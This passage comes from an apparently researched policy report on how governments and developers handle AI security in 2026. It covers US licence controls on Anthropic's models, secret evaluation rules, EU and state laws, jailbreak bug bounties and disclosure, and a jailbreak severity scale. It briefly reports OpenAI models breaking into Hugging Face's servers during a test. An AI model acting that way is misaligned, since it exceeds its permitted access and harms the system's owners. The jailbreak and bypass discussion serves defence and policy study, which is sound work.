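The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first while the heavily protected one stayed offline. This order makes more sense if the government's main concern was who could use the models than if it was the quality of Fable 5's safeguards.

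On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, its new model, GPT-5.6, would at first go only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI called the limit a short-term step. Officials had sent Anthropic its letter only two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

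Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier that blocks the reported bypass. According to Sobhan, Lutnick's reasons were Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for releasing its current and future models, and report malicious activity. According to its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic offered officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

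The full terms are not public, however, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm concludes that the voluntary order is coercive in practice. Kessler came close to agreeing when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

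Businesses outside the United States also lost access to the models but had no part in these negotiations. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and urged the European Union to develop AI under its own control.

### Rules that outsiders can't read

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August, the White House reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies and decided not to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public doesn't know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds are, or which organisations count as trusted partners.

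Some of this secrecy is defensible. If the NSA published its hacking test, developers could train their models to fail it, and foreign governments would learn what American intelligence considers dangerous. But neither reason justifies hiding how the government chooses trusted partners. A company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has a commercial advantage as well as a head start on repairing its software.

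Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* takes this worry further by pointing out that the order doesn't limit how long the partners' early access may last. Officials and a developer could in principle keep a model within a favoured group indefinitely. The essay also argues that large AI companies may like this arrangement because they can help write the rules and smaller rivals can't. The essay predates the framework and describes what the order permits, not what officials have done with it.

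CAISI has become less open too. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

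*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had started reporting informally to a White House office. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think the centre might get more money and attention if it were closer to the president. Both could happen, but outsiders will find it hard to detect interference while the centre publishes nothing.

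Other decisions in the autumn moved AI policy towards the White House and the intelligence agencies. At the end of September, Trump announced a voluntary safety pact with the heads of the leading AI companies (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply. A few days later, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

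The Commerce Department can regulate remote access through public rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, restricts sales of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The rule publicly lists which companies it covers and which uses it exempts. It took effect at once, but the public has 60 days to comment. The same document formally cancels a Biden administration rule, never enforced, that would have controlled exports of model parameters, even though the department had already used a private letter to restrict people who only wanted to ask a model questions.

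### Statutes in Europe, California and New York

Legislators in the European Union and two American states have put security duties into law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and the computers that hold them from hackers. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026. A separate part of the Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand attacks like data poisoning. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing that part.

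"Adequate" protection is vague, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply. A developer that signs must specify which attackers its security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This requirement is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. The developer must also report a serious security breach, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

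California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers of advanced models must publicly explain how they deal with catastrophic risks, including how they protect the parameters of unreleased models. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. A theft of parameters counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so foreign spies could steal a model and the developer would have no duty under this provision to tell the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

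| Measure | Start date | Can the government stop a model? | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | 12 June 2026, lifted 30 June | Yes, by requiring a licence | No |
| US executive order | 2 June 2026 | No | No, the test is classified |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Yes, after a set procedure | Yes, in general terms |
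| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | No | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No | Yes |

The federal government also opposes the state laws. In December 2025, Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI*. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but federal lawyers can challenge the law in court, and Congress could replace it.

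The EU's law comes closest to the transparent process Anthropic asked for. The Commission can evaluate a model and, if necessary, ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and the developer has a right to be heard. This would take much longer than an afternoon, and the delay could allow serious harm if a model were already helping people attack hospitals. For Fable 5, though, a few days of questions might have shown that other models could do the same things.

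### Fast action with a narrow aim

The main advantage of treating Fable 5 as a security matter was speed. No American law allowed the government to recall a chatbot for weak safeguards, but Lutnick could invoke national security and act three days after the release. This fits the pattern that securitisation theory describes. On the day the controls ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons.

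The speed came partly from skipping steps that might have prevented a mistake, such as showing the evidence to Anthropic or asking other departments to review it. Defenders were also harmed, because the organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software lost it for at least two weeks, while criminals could keep using whatever models they already had.

Developers still can't tell what would lead the government to act again. The universal jailbreaks British testers found for GPT-5.6 were a more serious weakness than the narrow bypass Anthropic described, yet OpenAI got a request while Anthropic got a binding order. The cases differ in that OpenAI hadn't yet released its model and could fix the jailbreaks testers reported. But with no published threshold, people look for other explanations, and Just Security mentions speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which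 the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

The measures also cover only some of the dangers. The NSA's test under the executive order concerns hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses might not count as a covered model. Export controls are aimed at foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a security researcher in London lost access. The following month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test that an American company was running, so there was no foreign user for an export licence to exclude.

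## How has the security framing changed research and disclosure?

While Claude Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how serious the reported jailbreak was, and they had no agreed scale for rating it. Software companies have had such a scale for software flaws for nearly two decades. AI developers are now borrowing severity ratings from computer security, along with red teaming, bug bounties and coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the company privately and publishes only after the company has had time to fix it.

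### Inviting outsiders to attack

AI researchers use the term "red teaming" more loosely than computer security specialists do. It can mean looking for almost any bad behaviour in a model, sometimes without the developer's permission. The method works well for AI because human testers adapt to what a model does, as real attackers would. But people who test a chatbot first have to agree on which answers count as failures, while a security team can usually tell whether someone has broken into a server.

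The developer usually decides which outsiders test its systems. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI selects outside red-teamers through an application process and commissions their work, which takes some of them as little as five to ten hours a year. The UK AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards by voluntary agreement. The institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it does this to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

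Bug bounties let more people look for weaknesses. In the AI Security Institute's September 2025 post *From bugs to bypasses*, Kate S of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and Robert Kirk of the institute considered how well bounties and disclosure schemes would work for AI safeguards, and broadly welcomed them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define clearly what counts as success, deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce.

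The advice about reproducing reports matters more for AI than for ordinary software. Following the steps in a bug report normally produces the same crash, but a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time. A developer therefore needs the whole conversation, the exact model version and how often the jailbreak worked.

Kate S and Kirk also warned that sorting reports takes considerable work and that having a scheme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Rowe explains in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that a developer without mature security management may mishandle reports. The post left some hard questions open, including how to handle an attack that works on several companies' models and how to judge the severity of a weakness without knowing where the model will be used.

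### Bugs and jailbreaks

In December 2021, the public learned of Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j. A huge number of business programs use this free component to log events. Its maintainers fixed the code over the following weeks, and installing the final version removed the flaw. Companies mainly struggled to find every copy in their systems.

Developers can't fix a jailbreak by correcting a faulty line of code, and a different wording may still work after they have trained the model against the reported one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, published in June 2026, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible hostile prompt. The proof doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works.

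One jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and each developer then has to retrain its own model or classifiers and test the result. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Log4j software library, also affected many companies, but the library's maintainers could write one patch for everyone.

Developers and outside researchers disagree about how long it should take to fix jailbreaks. Google says the work is long-term and spans several disciplines, which is one reason it gives for not running a disclosure scheme for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports them on speed, since Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks, but the classifier produced more false positives. Software patches seldom burden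 honest users in this way, so an AI developer may have reason to leave a minor jailbreak unfixed.

### Where to report a jailbreak

An outsider who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) describes security processes for AI as fragmented, with vendors differing in whether they acknowledge weaknesses specific to AI. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their ordinary schemes for reporting security flaws.

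Google directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack and no promise of a reply. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots of dangerous answers about chemical weapons, and received only an automatic response. This is one person's experience, and the company may have acted on the report without saying so.

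OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. It isn't clear whether someone who has signed may warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

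Anthropic's newer scheme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much closer to the custom in computer security. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it at a time agreed with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies, but the scheme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the government's intervention. The timing fits, but Anthropic may also treat cyber and biological risks differently because defenders can patch the software flaws that a jailbroken model finds, whereas nobody can quickly protect people against a new virus.

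Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from accepting reports. If a developer acknowledges a dangerous jailbreak and someone is later hurt, the record could help the victim show that the company was negligent. Legal scholars raised this possibility in 2024. There is little direct evidence that this fear explains any particular company's failure to respond, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the safety team was just overworked.

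Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive jailbreaks, rate them, notify every affected developer and set a date for publication. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI systems to that centre. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, but outsiders can't see how much they use the arrangement. A clearinghouse would make it possible to notify every affected developer at once, but many attackers would like to steal its collection of working jailbreaks.

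Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks himself, so both would benefit from better treatment of outside testers. They also know the present system well. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts inside the companies, finds that developers dispute the severity of the problems it reports and decide alone when to act.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

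After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Amazon, whose researchers had reported the Fable 5 bypass, is helping to develop it, along with Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

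| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack or target it works for | It works on a single software flaw | The same technique works for many tasks |
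| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

If capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops. Otherwise, the four scores add up to a provisional level. The assessor may not lower this level but may raise it, for example if the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon or attackers could combine it with another weakness.

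Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show why capability gain comes first. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a great many computers that nobody knew how to defend, so it would rate well above zero. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing over existing tools.

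The Frontier Model Forum notes that abilities that are advanced today may become routine, so a jailbreak's rating can go out of date. Someone has to reassess old jailbreaks to keep their ratings useful.

The example also shows how much the scale relies on judgement. If the technique used in 2021 had worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total. Anthropic lets assessors correct this by raising the level when a jailbreak reveals a new, critical flaw in widely used software. The rule is sensible, but two assessors could easily disagree about when to apply it.

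Capability gain also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices. That makes sense for finding obscure flaws, which only experts could do before. It is more questionable for a jailbreak that lets thousands of unskilled people carry out attacks that experts can already manage, because the number of attackers could increase.

### Who should keep the score?

Anthropic has a stake in how the scale works. It says the Amazon researchers' technique found flaws that weaker models could also find. By that account, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would score at or near zero for capability gain, which supports Anthropic's side of its argument with the government. Capability gain is still a reasonable measure, and most critics accept it. They object more to letting a developer decide how large the gain is.

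The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software companies rating the flaws in their own products, as some do, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to take over the scale. The newsletter's author helped found OWASP's competing system, AIVSS, so isn't neutral either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support a shared scale but note that developers like to advertise how well their models withstand attack, which gives them a reason to understate the severity of jailbreaks. They propose letting researchers appeal to an outside expert and having the company publish how often it overrules the expert.

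Another criticism is that the scale doesn't account for where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak might make a shop's chatbot say something embarrassing, or make an agent with access to a company's servers delete them. CVSS base scores have the same weakness. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US government has stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines for its agencies. But a developer can't know every customer's circumstances, so customers would have to do part of the assessment themselves, which many never did with CVSS.

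The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington proposed a different set of axes a few days before the controls on Fable 5 ended. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) would rate a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, how dangerous the resulting help is, how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and what it calls depth, which ranges from getting a single answer to working throughout an agent's long task. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, although a long attack needs a jailbreak that lasts.

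CNAS also proposes that the government's testing centre and the National Security Agency reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. In June 2026, such a test could have shown within days whether weaker models could also find the flaws found with Fable 5. Developers would no longer rate jailbreaks themselves, but the public might learn no more about the results than it does now, because the testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

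### What to publish

Publishing an attack lets users judge how far to trust a product and pressures its developer to fix it. It also lets other developers check their own models. But a working jailbreak is easier to use than most software exploits, because it may be text that anyone can copy into a chatbot.

Coordinated disclosure reduces this danger with an embargo, usually of a few months. The details of a software flaw do much less harm once most people have installed a patch. A jailbreak may never reach that point, because one company may fix its model while another does nothing, and copies of an open-weight model may never be fixed. An embargo that ends when the first developer fixes its model could therefore expose the customers of all the others.

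Researchers can avoid some of this by publishing less detail. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers at any time. The US Government Accountability Office took a similar approach to its chatbot tests.

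General descriptions also have drawbacks. Without the details, other researchers can't repeat a test, and a company can more easily dismiss a finding. Pliny's dispute with Anthropic would have been even harder to judge without any screenshots.

It is difficult to show how much attackers gain from published research. CNAS says that an automated method the UK institute announced in February 2026 began a new era in which jailbreaks are easier to find. CNAS gives two examples, jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, each of which the institute itself found within hours. Because the institute was using its own method, these cases show that the attack is powerful but not that publishing it helped anyone else.

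Secrecy can also fail if it drives researchers away. Some already publish their jailbreaks on X instead of signing an agreement. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report jailbreaks, someone malicious who finds one may sell it on the black market.

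### Legal protection for researchers

Someone who tests a chatbot without permission usually breaks its terms of use and may also fear prosecution. According to a summary by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* found that none of the seven leading developers it studied offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Some companies suspended the accounts of researchers who reported flaws. The study proposed a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules for testing in good faith.

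In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the country's main anti-hacking law. This is a policy for prosecutors, so a later administration can withdraw it and companies can still sue. HackerOne (2025), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, told the White House science office that the policy doesn't explicitly cover AI red teaming. The company asked for protection for people who look for harms unrelated to security, such as bias.

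HackerOne (2026) then announced its own framework, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, so the framework protects researchers only from companies that choose to join, and those may be the ones least likely to sue.

American copyright law also worries researchers because it prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted material such as software. Researchers asked for an exemption to study the trustworthiness of AI models, and the telecommunications agency supported them, but the government refused in 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own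 platforms, not from the prohibition. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy considered the decision a partial win because it implied that the usual AI red teaming techniques don't break that law. However, the decision doesn't help researchers whose accounts have been closed.

The U.S. Copyright Office reviews such exemptions every three years. In its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office says it intends to recommend renewing all the current exemptions except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research looks likely to continue. The first comments on new exemptions are due on 7 December 2026.

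Britain has promised to change its Computer Misuse Act of 1990 to give researchers a defence in court. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported in May 2026 that the planned defence would cover only scanning systems connected to the internet, and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, without checking whether it was real. People briefed on the plans said that only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the profession.

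The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office says it is still refining the proposal, and the CyberUp Campaign expects it to appear in a forthcoming National Security Bill (*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*). Even if it passes, a defence for scanning would do little to protect someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through prompts.

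### Misuse, alignment and bias

These reforms mainly help people who look for security flaws. Critics of the security framing worry that money and attention have also shifted toward security, leaving less for work on accidents, bias and alignment.

Five months after it was renamed, the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that has since grown to £27 million. Alignment researchers largely study models that misbehave when nobody is attacking them, so the fund is strong evidence that the institute did not abandon that subject. The fund is also large for an organisation whose own budget is roughly $80 million a year, although partners contribute to it and the grants run for longer than a year.

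Work on attacks was also growing long before governments changed their vocabulary. NIST counted thousands of papers on adversarial machine learning published by July 2024. Some of the newer work comes from computer security specialists who might otherwise have studied other software, so it can expand without taking anyone away from alignment. In October 2026, for instance, the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its list of research problems.

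Research on bias and everyday errors has gained less from the security framing. The UK institute says it never focused on bias, so its new name can't have displaced much work on the subject, but the Alignment Project doesn't fill the gap. The American centre's assigned tasks don't include bias, and its small budget leaves little room for other work. Public budgets don't show how much either government would have spent on bias under another label.

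Independent researchers face the same imbalance. They can apply for an Anthropic or OpenAI bounty by looking for a jailbreak about weapons. If they instead find that a medical chatbot gives worse advice to one group of patients, they have less legal protection and no comparable reward. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets hope to extend the methods for handling software flaws to a wider range of AI problems. A clearinghouse could accept the chatbot report, but it would need another scale to rate it, because CJS measures what an attacker gains and this problem involves no attacker.
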